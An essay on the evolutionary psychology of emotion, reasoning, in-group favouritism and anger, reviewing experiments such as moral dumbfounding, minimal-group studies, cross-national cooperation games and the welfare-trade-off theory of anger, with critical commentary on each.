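Suppose that ten thieves consider taking the briefcase over the years, and that the owner replaces it whenever he doesn't get it back. The calculating owner loses $200 each time, or $2,000 altogether. The owner with a temper loses $300 each time a thief goes ahead. If a fraction d of the thieves leave him alone, he loses

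10 × (1 − d) × $300,

which is less than $2,000 when d is more than one third. If his temper puts off half of them, he loses $1,500. If nobody can tell that he has a temper, it puts off none of them and he loses $3,000, so he would have done better to calculate.

Guilt can do the same for promises. A shopkeeper opening a second branch needs a manager who won't steal even when nobody is checking, and is more likely to hire someone who would obviously feel terrible about stealing. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether strangers can judge each other's trustworthiness. People talked for half an hour and then played a single round of a game in which each could cooperate or cheat. About a quarter of them cheated, but among those whose partners had predicted it, more than half did. People could judge each other to some extent, though they wrongly suspected many honest partners.

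An obvious difficulty is that someone who could fake a temper would deter thieves without going to court. Frank answers that real emotion shows in ways that are hard to fake. In *Emotions as strategic signals*, Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel (2004) object to the game theory behind his account. They argue that Frank relies on the philosopher David Gauthier's idea that a rational person can adopt a policy of cooperating with other cooperators and stick to it when cheating would benefit them more. The usual criticism of this idea is that a good reason to adopt a policy isn't a reason to keep to it once the other person has cooperated. Frank can avoid some of this by saying that people don't choose to feel guilty, but then his theory is about how emotions affect people and no longer about what a rational player would do.

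Commitment can also go badly wrong. Frank's book begins with a revenge massacre in the Hatfield–McCoy feud, and Prospect points out that it only brought revenge on the killers. When both families are ready to avenge any death, however much it harms them, one killing can start a series that neither side can safely stop.

Frank's theory gives a reason to expect anger to resist reasoning. The thief stays away only if he believes the owner won't calm down and work out whether retaliating is worthwhile, so natural selection may have favoured anger that people can't easily talk themselves out of. But the owner gains only if other people can see his temper, and mostly if he will deal with them again, so the theory doesn't justify anger at an anonymous stranger online. Sripada and Stich accept what Damasio and Frank say about the uses of emotion, but argue that it is "only part of the story", because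 emotions often depend on harmful values.

### Whether reasoning mostly makes excuses

In 2000 Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy read 30 students a story, as part of an interview, about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex while on holiday together. The siblings use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret that makes them feel closer. Only 20 per cent of the students said this was all right. The interviewer then argued with the reasons the others gave. If a student mentioned birth defects, for example, the interviewer pointed out the contraception. Many students gave up one reason after another but still insisted that it was wrong, and some admitted they couldn't explain why. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

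Haidt went on to argue that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people then reason like a lawyer defending a client, not like a judge looking for the truth. Other research suggests that people also misreport the causes of choices that don't involve morality. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as the reason. Even Maia and McClelland, who doubt that hidden signals guide the card players, accept that people sometimes explain their choices without mentioning what influenced them.

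Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that Haidt's students may have had good reasons for their judgments. In their own studies, people tended not to believe the story's claim that the sex was harmless. A student who thinks that siblings who have sex usually regret it has no reason to believe an interviewer who says that no harm was done. When Royzman and colleagues excluded everyone who doubted that the act was harmless or thought that it broke a moral rule, the rate of dumbfounding was not significantly different from zero.

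But people who agree with a reason a researcher offers may not have based their judgement on it. In *Reasons or Rationalizations*, Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2020) therefore excluded people only if they had also come up with the reason themselves and, in two of the studies, applied it consistently to other cases. Few people met these conditions, and dumbfounding reappeared. This seems the fairer test, though people can have a good reason they struggle to put into words.

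People who start from an intuition may still change their minds if they hear a good argument. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) gave people the same story with either a weak or a strong argument in defence of Julie and Mark. The weak argument was that their having sex added to the amount of love in the world. The strong one was that disgust at incest evolved because it prevented unhealthy children, which contraception had already ruled out. People who had to think for two minutes before answering were more accepting after the strong argument than after the weak one, while people who answered straight away were not. Those who had time to think seem to have revised an evolved reaction after hearing why it might not apply, though one experiment can't establish how often this happens.

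### Why groups can reason better than their members

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved for argument. Speakers needed to persuade people who wouldn't just take their word for it, and listeners needed to tell good arguments from bad ones to avoid being misled. If so, people should be biased and rather lazy when they argue for their own side, but more careful when they judge other people's arguments.

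Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues (2016) tested this by asking people to solve reasoning problems and explain their answers, and later to judge explanations presented as other participants'. One of these was really the person's own. Among those who didn't notice, 56 per cent rejected their own argument in one experiment and 58 per cent in another, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong. So they could find the flaw, but hadn't looked for it when they knew the argument was theirs.

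Groups can benefit from this, because each member checks the others. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave students the abstract "if p then q" task. Only 9 per cent of those working alone solved it, compared with 15 of 20 groups of five or six (75 per cent). If each person has a 9 per cent chance of solving the task alone, the chance that a group of six contains at least one solver is 1 − 0.91⁶, or about 43 per cent. Many groups must therefore have worked out together an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

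This doesn't show what reasoning evolved for, since a second person may catch a mistake whatever caused it. The rule task also has an answer that one member can prove to the others, which a quarrel often doesn't. Mercier and Sperber themselves expect a group to do badly if everyone already agrees, because its members will mostly give each other more reasons for the same view.

### Whether any of this rules out override

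Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, argue that reasoning and emotion arise from overlapping brain networks, and criticise dual-process theory partly for this reason. If they are right, it may seem that there is nothing separate from emotion to override it. The amygdala, often called the brain's fear centre, also responds to good events and to uncertainty. It exchanges signals with areas involved in deliberate thought, and the prefrontal cortex can strengthen its responses as well as weaken them. Two other areas often labelled emotional are also active during effort and mental control. Conti and colleagues therefore prefer to ask what state the whole network is in and what helps it move to another.

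They nevertheless write that people "can and do override affective impulses", and they are right that shared networks don't prevent this. Breathing is automatic, but a swimmer can briefly hold her breath using the same muscles she breathes with. Conti and colleagues are more concerned with how people can make a change last. They suggest that activities that engage the emotions, such as music or theatre, may work better than the same content without the emotional engagement, but say nobody has yet tested this directly.

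Hume's claim is also compatible with override. If he is right, a person who resists an impulse is acting on another desire, but she still resists the impulse, and may have needed reasoning to see that the two conflicted. In Damasio's account, override depends partly on emotion, because his patients had less emotion than most people to interfere with their reasoning but were worse at stopping themselves.

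Only the claim about excuses could rule out reason overriding a reaction, and only if reasoning never did anything except defend conclusions people had already reached. The experiments contradict that extreme version, since people rejected their own bad arguments when they thought someone else had made them, and groups found answers that their members had missed. The evidence fits a weaker version much better, in which people who reason alone mostly find support for what they already feel. The woman with the phone at midnight may only be thinking of better reasons to send her reply. She is more likely to see what is wrong with it if she shows it to a friend who isn't angry.

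## In-group favouritism: how fixed it is and whether it still pays

A friend who reads the woman's angry reply may notice what is wrong with it, but may also take her side just because they are friends. In-group favouritism is the general habit of treating members of one's own group better than outsiders. The group can be a nation, a religion, or one that people joined five minutes ago.

Around 1970 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues in Bristol told schoolboys of 14 and 15 that they were grouping them by how they guessed numbers of dots, or by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but actually grouped them at random. Each boy then divided points, which were worth money, between two others, knowing only which group each belonged to. He couldn't give himself anything, yet most boys gave more to their own group. One set of options ran from 7 points for a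 member of their own group and 1 for an outsider to 19 for the member and 25 for the outsider. The last option gave their own group the most, but many boys gave their group fewer points so that the other group wouldn't get ahead.

### Pride and expected favours

Tajfel and his colleague John Turner thought that people get some of their pride from the groups they belong to, so they want their group to compare well with others. This idea, called social identity theory, explains why boys would give up points to keep their group ahead.

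The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi thought the boys were generous to their own group because they expected its other members to be generous to them. People in a group usually help one another, and someone who never helps may stop getting help. In 1993 Yamagishi and his colleagues tested his explanation by paying some participants a fixed amount, so that nobody else's choices could affect what they earned. These participants stopped favouring their own group. In a later experiment, people gave more money to a member of their group only if the recipient would know which group the giver belonged to.

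Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined 212 results in 2014 and found that people cooperated somewhat more with their own group (an effect size of 0.32), especially when both sides knew each other's group. Pride shouldn't depend on what the recipient knows, so these results support Yamagishi's view that people favour their group because they hope for favours in return. But pride better explains why a boy would give his own group fewer points in order to hold the other group back, since hoping for favours from his group gives him no obvious reason to do so.

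### Whether favouritism is an adaptation to war

Neither explanation accounts for why people divide the world into groups so readily. In *Groups in Mind*, Tooby and Cosmides argue that the mind has mechanisms for forming alliances because our ancestors often fought in groups. Two people can usually defeat one, so someone with allies could take more and lose less. But each ally would prefer the others to take the risks. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that spears and other fast weapons helped, because nobody could tell in advance who would get hurt. A fighter could then expect an average share of the danger, even if he was braver than the rest.

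In a 2007 computer simulation, Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles showed how war could favour people who make sacrifices for their own group and are hostile to others. Such people should have fewer children than neighbours who stay at home, but groups with many of them win more wars. A made-up example shows how winning can outweigh the loss. Suppose one group of 100 people has 60 fighters and another group of 100 has 20, so 40 per cent of all 200 people are fighters. The rest stay at home and have 2 children each, while the fighters, some of whom die young, average 1.8. Children take after their parents.

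If neither group wins, the next generation has 144 fighters and 240 others, and the share of fighters falls to 37.5 per cent. If the first group wins and half of the second group's children die, it has 126 fighters and 160 others, and the share rises to 44 per cent. In both cases fighters have fewer children than the others in their group, so they spread only if groups destroy each other often enough. Choi and Bowles's simulated populations could also settle into long periods of peace, in which most people tolerated outsiders but made no sacrifices for anyone.

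How often early humans fought is uncertain. Tooby and Cosmides think war is older than our species, since chimpanzees raid their neighbours, and they cite small societies in which a third of men die violently. The philosophers Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, describe the evidence as more mixed. Bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, and their groups get on fairly peacefully. Archaeologists have found no skeletons with spear points in them from the period in which human morality probably emerged, though few skeletons of that age survive. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly argues that war began only with farming, when groups became rich enough to survive having enemies.

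Buchanan and Powell still think that early groups often fought, and part of their reason is that people everywhere favour their own group today. This is a reasonable guess, but using it as evidence that war produced favouritism would be circular.

Bartusevičius, Amini Hajibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from over 30 studies suggests the existence of evolved adaptations*, looked for adaptations to war in living people. They ran 25 exploratory experiments with about 5,000 Americans, then tested 14 hypotheses in preregistered studies with about 12,000 more. The results supported 11 of them. People automatically noticed simple drawings of groups, counted their members efficiently and made fine judgements of how dangerous the groups looked. Men counted faster and more accurately than women, while women and physically weaker participants overestimated the numbers. Overestimating makes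 sense as error management, since someone likely to lose a fight has more to fear from missing an attacker than from imagining one.

The experiments are good evidence that people assess groups quickly. Bartusevičius and colleagues tested several other explanations, but Americans may learn some of this skill from watching groups confront each other in sport and films. Only studies in very different societies could show how much. The experiments also didn't measure whom people favour. People could have evolved to spot a war party and still favour their own group mainly because they expect favours from it.

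### How common the bias is

*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) measured favouritism between nations by having 18,411 people play a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players can give up something to provide the other with a larger benefit. Both do well if both help, but each does best by accepting help and giving none. People cooperated more with compatriots than with foreigners or strangers of unknown nationality, and this favouritism was similar in strength across the 42 nations. They favoured compatriots even when their choices were private, which suggests that they weren't only protecting their reputations.

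Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, tested favouritism in newly created groups instead of nations. They assigned 1,850 people to teams based on a task about colours, then repeatedly asked them to choose between keeping more money and giving up a little so that another player got much more. The odds of choosing the generous option were 4.57 times as high when the other player was a teammate. At that ratio, someone who is generous to outsiders a fifth of the time would be generous to teammates slightly more than half the time.

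This is a large effect for teams that meant nothing to participants an hour earlier, and it appeared in every country. But before making their choices, participants had competed for a bonus against a member of the other team, which gave them a reason to see that team as rivals. Generous people discriminated more than selfish ones, presumably because someone who gives nothing to anyone can't give more to one team than the other.

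Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup also tracked participants' eyes through their webcams. On average, people who had checked which team the other player was on took about 4 per cent longer to decide when that player was a teammate, and looked at slightly more of the information. The pattern varied between countries and reversed in some. Still, the average result doesn't suggest that favouring one's own side is a hasty reaction that people would correct if they stopped to think.

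An average preference for compatriots can hide many people who do the opposite. Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024), in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, reanalysed the data from the 42 nations and found that 48 per cent of participants cooperated more with compatriots, 32 per cent cooperated less with them, and 20 per cent treated both groups the same. Some of the 32 per cent may not really prefer foreigners, because a person who answers carelessly will rarely treat both groups exactly alike and is about as likely to favour one as the other. Even so, fewer than half of participants showed the bias that the average suggests is universal.

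In the same work, Romano and colleagues asked people in 51 nations to play a game of attack and defence. Each player starts with 10 units of money and secretly decides how many to spend. If the attacker spends more than the defender, the attacker takes whatever the defender has left. For example, an attacker who spends 4 against a defender who spends 3 ends with 13, and the defender ends with nothing. Otherwise, both keep what they didn't spend. People spent more on both attack and defence when playing against compatriots, and earned less as a result, although Romano and colleagues had expected them to fight less.

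A further experiment in Britain found both tendencies in the same sample. Participants entrusted more money to fellow citizens than to foreigners, but also spent more on attacking fellow citizens. How much people cooperated in one game was almost unrelated to how hard they competed in the other. Romano and colleagues think people compete harder with those nearby when they feel resources within the group are scarce. This is plausible, since the people most likely to help someone are often the ones who want the same job or flat.

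A group can also be too weak, or too poorly regarded, for its members to favour it. Espín, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups*, studied a mentoring programme for young adults in southern Spain. Of the 194 participants, 112 had grown up in care, a group often suspected of crime and drug use. Each participant played a prisoner's dilemma with someone from their own training centre and with someone from another. Sixteen per cent cooperated only with the partner from their own centre, 16 per cent only with the partner from the other, and the rest treated both alike.

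This average of zero concealed a difference between two groups. People who had grown up in care cooperated less with their own centre when more of the people there had also grown up in care, while the others cooperated more when more of the people there had not. Both groups therefore preferred people who hadn't been in care. Members of a stigmatised group may come to share other people's low opinion of it, and neither pride nor expected favours easily explains this. But those who had been in care favoured their centre more the longer they had attended it. The sample is small, and most studies find favouritism on average, so the result mainly shows that membership alone isn't always enough to produce it.

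### Whether people have to notice race

Even if people always favour some group, it may not always be the same one. Psychologists used to think that people can't help noticing a stranger's race, sex and age. Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001), in *Can race be erased?*, proposed that race is different. Our ancestors met people of both sexes and all ages, but hardly ever people of another race, so natural selection can't have produced a mechanism for noticing race. They suggested that people notice it because the mind keeps track of alliances, and in some societies race is a clue to who sides with whom. If so, people should pay less attention to race when it stops being a clue.

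In one experiment, participants watched eight basketball players from two rival teams argue about a fight. Each team had two black and two white players. Participants later had to remember who had said what, and their mistakes showed how they had grouped the players. Someone who paid attention to race would confuse a white player with another white player more often than with a black player. When the teams wore different coloured shirts, participants made more mistakes within teams and fewer within races.

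Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014), in *Can race really be erased?*, repeated the experiment with 463 people. The shirts again reduced the attention people paid to race, but only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect was 0.09, compared with 0.18 and 0.28 in the original experiments. People still confused players of the same race with one another fairly often.

The design also had a flaw that over a thousand citing papers had missed. Pietraszewski (2021) explains in *The correct way to test the hypothesis* that the teams were racially mixed whether or not they wore different shirts, and participants could always tell the teams apart by what the players said. The experiment had therefore tested the effect of shirts, not of alliances. Pietraszewski ran the missing comparison, with the same faces and shirts but no teams. Without teams, participants' mistakes followed race very strongly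 (0.75 on the same kind of scale) and sex slightly more strongly (0.80). With mixed teams, the figure for race fell to about 0.5 in two versions of the test, and the figure for sex fell less.

Conflict isn't necessary for this. According to *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, when racially mixed groups cooperated peacefully, the figure for race fell from 0.74 to 0.40 for male faces and from 0.50 to 0.08, nearly zero, for female faces.

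The alliance hypothesis has held up in a better test than the one that made it famous, but the experiments measured what people remembered a few minutes later, not how they treated anyone. Participants who paid less attention to race were still dividing people into sides, but had begun to do it by team. After the experiment, they go back to places where race may still predict who lives near whom and who votes with whom, so on this hypothesis they should start noticing it again.

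### Whether concern for outsiders has a limit

Some writers, whom Buchanan and Powell call "evoconservatives", conclude from our tribal past that people can't care much about outsiders. Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle*, names Stephen Asma and Jonathan Haidt as examples and sets out the argument. People evolved to care about others because groups whose members helped each other did better than their rivals. Help for outsiders brought no such benefit, so natural selection worked against it. Evoconservatives therefore hold that a political programme that needs people to care about everyone equally, such as open borders, will fail or soon collapse.

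Buchanan and Powell reply that hostility to outsiders works much like the armour of some water fleas. These fleas grow spines and a helmet only if they detect the chemical traces of predators while they are developing. Armour slows a flea down and takes energy to grow, so a flea does better without it in safe water. Buchanan and Powell think hostility is likewise a response to signs that outsiders bring violence, disease or competition for food. A group that was hostile to all outsiders would have missed chances to trade, find allies and marry, all of which hunter-gatherers do with other groups.

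If they are right, concern for outsiders is a "luxury good" that becomes common only where life is fairly safe. It can shrink again if conditions get worse or people merely believe they have. A politician who wants people to fear a minority doesn't need a real threat, because people learn about other groups largely from what others tell them.

As evidence, Buchanan and Powell cite experiments in which people from societies with developed markets divided money more fairly with strangers than people from societies without such markets. This fits their view, but fair dealing may also help markets develop. They also cite research linking prejudice against outsiders to high rates of infectious disease.

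Further tests across many countries have given mixed results. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found more favouritism in countries with less effective governments, as Buchanan and Powell would expect. Favouritism was also greater where more people had died of COVID-19, but smaller where the burden of disease had been heavier in the past. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup take both disease findings as support for the idea that insecurity increases favouritism, though the second seems to contradict it. Romano and colleagues also found similar levels of national favouritism in 42 very different nations, which we would not expect if harsh conditions made a big difference.

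There is better evidence that people's bias depends on which outsiders they are dealing with. The University of Cologne's *People like to share* (2025) reports a study in which 6,182 people from 25 nations divided money with people from each of the other nations. Almost 90 per cent shared more with compatriots than with foreigners, but they gave less to people from countries their own had been in conflict with, and more to people from culturally similar countries. In *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) also found that bias varied from one out-group to another among groups involved in real conflicts. They hadn't expected this, and existing models of how generosity and hostility evolved together don't account for it. One idea that could is that people react to signs of threat, as long as those signs concern a specific group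 and not just general hardship.

Sauer accepts much of what Buchanan and Powell say but thinks they concede the argument, because concern for outsiders is most needed in poor and violent places, where, on their own theory, people won't feel it. He would rather rely on institutions that work however people feel about each other. He also thinks that reducing disgust at a despised group may achieve more than trying to increase sympathy for it.

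His objection is good if people must become tolerant before conditions can improve, but weaker if a few can start to cooperate while conditions are still bad. In 2020 Salma Mousa published an experiment with Christian footballers in Iraq whom Islamic State had driven from their homes. She randomly assigned them to amateur teams that were all Christian or that included Muslims. Players on mixed teams were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize, and to be training with Muslims six months later. But they weren't clearly more willing to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul. So people can learn to cooperate with outsiders soon after a war, though what they learn about teammates may not extend to strangers.

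### Taking sides in politics

Political parties are a modern example of groups that compete for power. In *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people treat arguments as soldiers. Once they pick a side, they feel they must defend every argument for it, as though admitting that one was weak would help the enemy. He attributes this to the ancestral environment, where he says being on the wrong side of a political argument could get a person killed. He therefore advises against using examples from current politics to teach people to reason.

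The description will be familiar to anyone who has argued about an election, but the essay offers no evidence for the explanation. Well-documented cases of people being killed for backing the wrong faction come from places like ancient Rome, which are far too recent to count as the ancestral environment. Belonging to a group and sticking to it may simply have been useful, whatever the group was for. This would explain why people can be as loyal to a football club as to a political party.

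In *Tribalism is Human Nature*, Clark, Liu and colleagues (2019) give two reasons why loyalty to a group might distort what people believe. Stating a belief shows other members that one is on their side, and holding it despite contrary evidence is even more convincing. People also argue better for things they sincerely believe, which helps the group win others over. Clark and colleagues therefore expect bias to be strongest on questions that matter morally to the group and have no clear answer.

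They also expect liberals and conservatives to be about equally biased, since both have the same evolutionary history. An analysis of 51 American experiments supports this, finding almost the same average bias on both sides, though each side can be more biased on particular issues. In one typical design, people judged the methods of a study on whether the death penalty deters crime, and rated the same methods more highly when the results agreed with their politics.

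This is evidence against the view that only one's opponents are biased, but it is weaker evidence about where the bias comes from, because any habit of mind that liberals and conservatives share, whether evolved or learned, would produce the same symmetry. Some of what the experiments measure may not be a mistake. Someone who has read ten good studies showing that the death penalty doesn't deter crime has a reason to look harder for flaws in an eleventh that finds it does. Since the experiments didn't try to remove the bias, they can't support Clark and colleagues' claim that it is "nearly ineradicable".

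### What reduces the bias

Contact between groups is the method with the most evidence for reducing prejudice. In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies and found that people with more contact with a group were less prejudiced against it, with a correlation of about 0.21. But tolerant people may seek out more contact, so experiments that assign people to it at random are more convincing. In 2019 Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green found only 27 such experiments that measured prejudice at least a day later. The average effect size was 0.39, so the average person who had contact was less prejudiced than about 65 per cent of those who didn't. The effect on racial and ethnic prejudice was weaker, and there was almost no evidence about those prejudices in older adults.

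In 2023 Jasper Van Assche and colleagues used surveys of almost 64,000 people in 19 countries to test whether contact fails when people feel threatened, which would strengthen Sauer's objection. The link between contact and lower prejudice was as strong among people who felt threatened by the other group (a correlation of 0.19) as among those who didn't (0.18). Surveys like these can't prove that contact reduced prejudice, but they give no sign that fear cancels its benefits.

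Implicit-bias training has a much worse record. It is meant to weaken associations that people may not know they have, such as being quicker to connect black faces with unpleasant words. In 2016 Calvin Lai and colleagues tested nine short exercises on more than 6,000 students. All nine reduced the bias immediately, but none of the reductions lasted until the students were retested hours or days later. In 2019 Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies and found that exercises could slightly change people's scores on tests of implicit bias, but without a matching change in their behaviour. Most of the studies involved a single short session, so they give employers little reason to expect much from an afternoon's course, but they don't rule out a benefit from longer programmes.

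Employers can also give bias fewer chances to affect a decision. In 2000 Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse reported that women did better in orchestra auditions when a screen hid the musicians from the judges, although critics have since pointed out how imprecise the estimates were. Hiding people's identity can also backfire. In one experiment, French firms that received CVs without names or addresses became less likely to interview applicants from immigrant backgrounds and poor neighbourhoods. The firms had volunteered, and had probably been making allowances for disadvantage that the anonymous CVs concealed.

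In at least one case, people seem to have corrected their own bias. Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers found that professional basketball referees in the United States called relatively more fouls on players of a different race from their own. Newspapers reported the finding in 2007, and the difference disappeared in the following seasons, although the league said it had taken no action. Price, Wolfers and Devin Pope concluded that the referees had probably changed their behaviour once they knew about the bias. This is much closer to an override than anything in the training studies. But referees make many decisions in public, which statisticians can check for bias, while a manager who hires four people a year may never learn of a bias that needs correcting.

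### Who still gains

Faria, Anomaly and Willy (2024) argue in *Enlightened Tribalism* that favouring one's own group still raises fitness. They imagine two sets of genes, one that makes people help outsiders only when their own group benefits, and one that makes people generous even to those who give nothing back. The first should spread, because its carriers accept others' generosity and keep their own resources for the group. They add that many poorer countries, which they consider more tribal, have higher birth rates than rich, cosmopolitan ones.

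The thought experiment works only if generous people can't recognise and avoid those who never return a favour. The comparison of birth rates is weaker, because poor countries also have less contraception and less schooling for girls. Faria and colleagues accept that tribalism is only one influence among several. Many children of tribal parents also grow up less tribal, and may move to a rich country and have small families. Nobody has shown that favouring one's own group today leads a person to have more descendants.

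In-group favouritism serves people's own goals best where they can't rely on outsiders. A trader in a country with corrupt courts may be wise to deal only with relatives and neighbours, who will lose their good name if they cheat. The condition that made favouritism useful still holds there, so the bias isn't a mismatch. Where courts enforce contracts, a trader who avoids outsiders loses good customers and gains little safety.

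A partisan can also gain from a bias that makes their beliefs less accurate. Clark and colleagues point out that one person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, while disagreeing with friends about it can mean losing them. Each person may be better off believing what the group believes, but if millions do so, they may vote for a policy that harms them.

The effect on well-being is harder to judge. Faria and colleagues say that belonging to a tribe gives people meaning and security, and that favouring one's own group doesn't require hostility to others. Buchanan and Powell agree that favouritism and hostility are different, but point out that favouritism alone can still do outsiders a lot of harm. How much harm it does depends on which group has more to give. Suppose 100 managers each choose between two equally good applicants, one from a majority group and one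 from a minority, and managers pick the applicant from their own group 60 per cent of the time. If 90 of the managers belong to the majority, its applicants get 58 of the jobs (54 from majority managers and 4 from minority managers) and minority applicants get 42, even though both groups of managers are equally biased.

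## Anger: what it is for, when it helps and how far it can be controlled

People often get angry when their interests seem to matter too little to others. Aaron Sell, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argue in their recalibrational theory that anger evolved as a way of bargaining for better treatment.

### How anger could work as bargaining

People can get someone to treat them better by threatening to harm them or to stop helping them. Sell, Sznycer and colleagues (2017), in *The grammar of anger*, argue that anger prepares people to do either. An angry man may pound the table in front of a stranger who has cheated him, or stop lending his car to a friend who never returns favours. He needn't realise that he is bargaining. UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB Study Links Strength and Beauty to Anger, Pro-War Attitudes* describes anger as a "nonconscious bargaining system".

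In this theory, people bargain over the welfare trade-off ratio, which is the weight one person gives another's welfare relative to their own when deciding. If Ann's ratio towards Ben is 0.5, she treats a loss of 10 to Ben as if it were a loss of 5 to herself. She will impose that loss on him if she gains 6 by it, but not if she gains 4. More generally, someone with a ratio of w imposes a cost k for a gain g only when g is more than w × k, which means that

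w < g/k.

Ben can't see Ann's ratio, but he can work out an upper limit from what she does. If she makes him lose 10 so that she can gain 2, her ratio towards him must be below 0.2. If she gains 8 for the same loss, he learns only that it is below 0.8. Suppose he thinks her ratio should be at least 0.5. Only the gain of 2 shows that it is lower than that, so the theory predicts that he will be angrier when she gains less.

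Equity theory, a rival account, holds that people get angry about inequality. It therefore predicts the opposite, with more anger when Ann gains 8 and ends up 18 ahead of Ben than when she gains 2 and ends up 12 ahead.

Ben's reasoning works only if Ann knew what she would gain, how much someone else would lose and that this person would be Ben. A student who takes an umbrella from a stand without knowing whose it is reveals little about how much she values its owner. Sell and colleagues therefore predict that people will be angrier with someone who singled them out.

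The theory fits some familiar facts about quarrels. A sincere apology often ends them even without compensation, which makes sense if angry people mainly want better treatment in future. Most angry people argue rather than hit anyone, and those who become violent usually begin with threats and stop if the other person backs down.

Sell and colleagues also discuss a husband whose wife discovers his affair. If he says the other woman was irresistible, he makes his gain look larger, but he also gives his wife more reason to think he will leave her. If he says the other woman meant nothing, he implies that he hurt his wife for almost nothing. The other woman's beauty can therefore both excuse him and make things worse, which is hard to explain if anger is just a learned association with certain facts.

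### What imagined offences can show

Sell and colleagues tested these predictions in 23 experiments in the United States, Australia, Romania, India, Turkey and among the Shuar of Ecuador. In one, people imagined that a classmate pushed in front of them at a pay phone and made them miss their bus. They then learned that the classmate was calling to save a winning lottery ticket, worth either $1,000 or $5 in the American version. In all five industrial countries, people were angrier when the ticket was worth less, with effect sizes from 0.39 in Romania to 1.15 in the United States.

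Shuar men and women heard stories about a visitor who borrowed something without asking. Women were less angry about a missing cooking pot if the visitor had used it to brew a drink for the president of the Shuar Federation than if she had brewed it for her husband. Men were about equally angry whether the visitor had taken their chainsaw to cut firewood or to clear a tree that was blocking his truck's way home. Sell and colleagues suggest that the men's anger differed little because firewood is also a large benefit to people who cook with it. This explanation is reasonable, but they thought of it after seeing the result and didn't interview the men to check it.

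In another story, a prankster put a slug in someone's lunch. People were angrier if he had known whose lunch it was. The effect size ranged from 0.63 in India to 2.6 in the United States.

The remaining experiments were about excuses. People who imagined being the offender preferred to say that they had done little harm or gained a lot, and these excuses also calmed people who imagined being the victim. For example, a Shuar villager whose dog had attacked the neighbour's chickens would do better to say that he untied the dog because of a jaguar than to say that he needed the rope for his hammock. Some effect sizes were as high as 8, but each person rated opposite excuses from the same list, which probably exaggerated the differences.

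Righi and Silva Júnior (2025), in *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*, repeated the tests with 225 Brazilians, three quarters of them women. The effect size was 0.55 for the lottery ticket and 1.37 for the prank. On a scale from −3 to 3, learning that the ticket was valuable, and so a good reason for the offence, lowered people's anger by 0.86, while learning that it was nearly worthless hardly changed it. Personality mattered less than the researchers had expected, although more narcissistic people reacted more strongly when the prankster had singled them out.

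These results are unusually consistent for psychology, but participants only imagined situations such as missing a bus. Righi and Silva Júnior explain that they were trying to prompt the judgements behind anger, not anger itself. People who say how angry they would be may be drawing on general knowledge of what annoys people. Someone who excuses the $1,000 phone call when imagining it might still be furious if it really happened.

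The experiments are weaker evidence still that natural selection produced the pattern. People in Brazil and Ecuador could have learned the same rules without inheriting them, since people everywhere live with others who sometimes put themselves first and grow up hearing excuses like "I didn't know it was yours". Sell and colleagues point out that courts and onlookers tend to be harsher on criminals who choose their victims at random, yet people in the experiments were less angry at a prankster who had done so. They can't, then, simply have absorbed society's view. But they could have learned from experience that someone who singles them out once may do it again.

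### Whether stronger people get angrier

If anger is a form of bargaining, people who can do others a lot of harm or good should expect better treatment and get angry more readily when they don't get it, because they have more to bargain with. In 2009 Sell, Tooby and Cosmides reported that stronger men among American students were more prone to anger, felt more entitled to good treatment and said they won more of their conflicts. They reported the same pattern for more attractive women. Hagen and Rosenström (2016), in *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model*, cite a similar finding among Aka hunter-gatherers in central Africa, who rated the stronger members of their community as angrier.

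Cosmides and Tooby report that stronger men also approve more of using force in conflicts where their own strength plays no part. *The importance of physical strength to human males* (Sell, Hone and Pound, 2012) found that action stars believed more in the usefulness of war than other Hollywood actors did, although a man's strength has almost no effect on the outcome of a modern war. If these attitudes evolved when a man's own strength helped to decide whether his side won, they are now mismatched to modern conflict. But men who already admire toughness are also more likely to lift weights and audition for action films, so these findings don't establish that strength causes the attitudes.

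Later studies have often failed to find a link between strength and anger. *Disgust, Anger, and Aggression* (Tybur, Molho and colleagues, 2020) measured the strength of people at a Dutch university and asked how they would feel about a man at a party who flicked cigarette ash on a pile of jackets. Neither strength nor attractiveness predicted how angry they would be. Only 92 were men, so the study could have missed a modest effect. But *An integrative study of facultative personality calibration* (von Borell, Kordsmeyer and colleagues, 2019) tested 284 men in two samples and didn't find that stronger men were more prone to anger either. *Physical strength, fighting ability, and aggressiveness in adolescents* covered 288 Spanish teenagers, and boys aged 17 and 18 were the only group in which better fighters were angrier.

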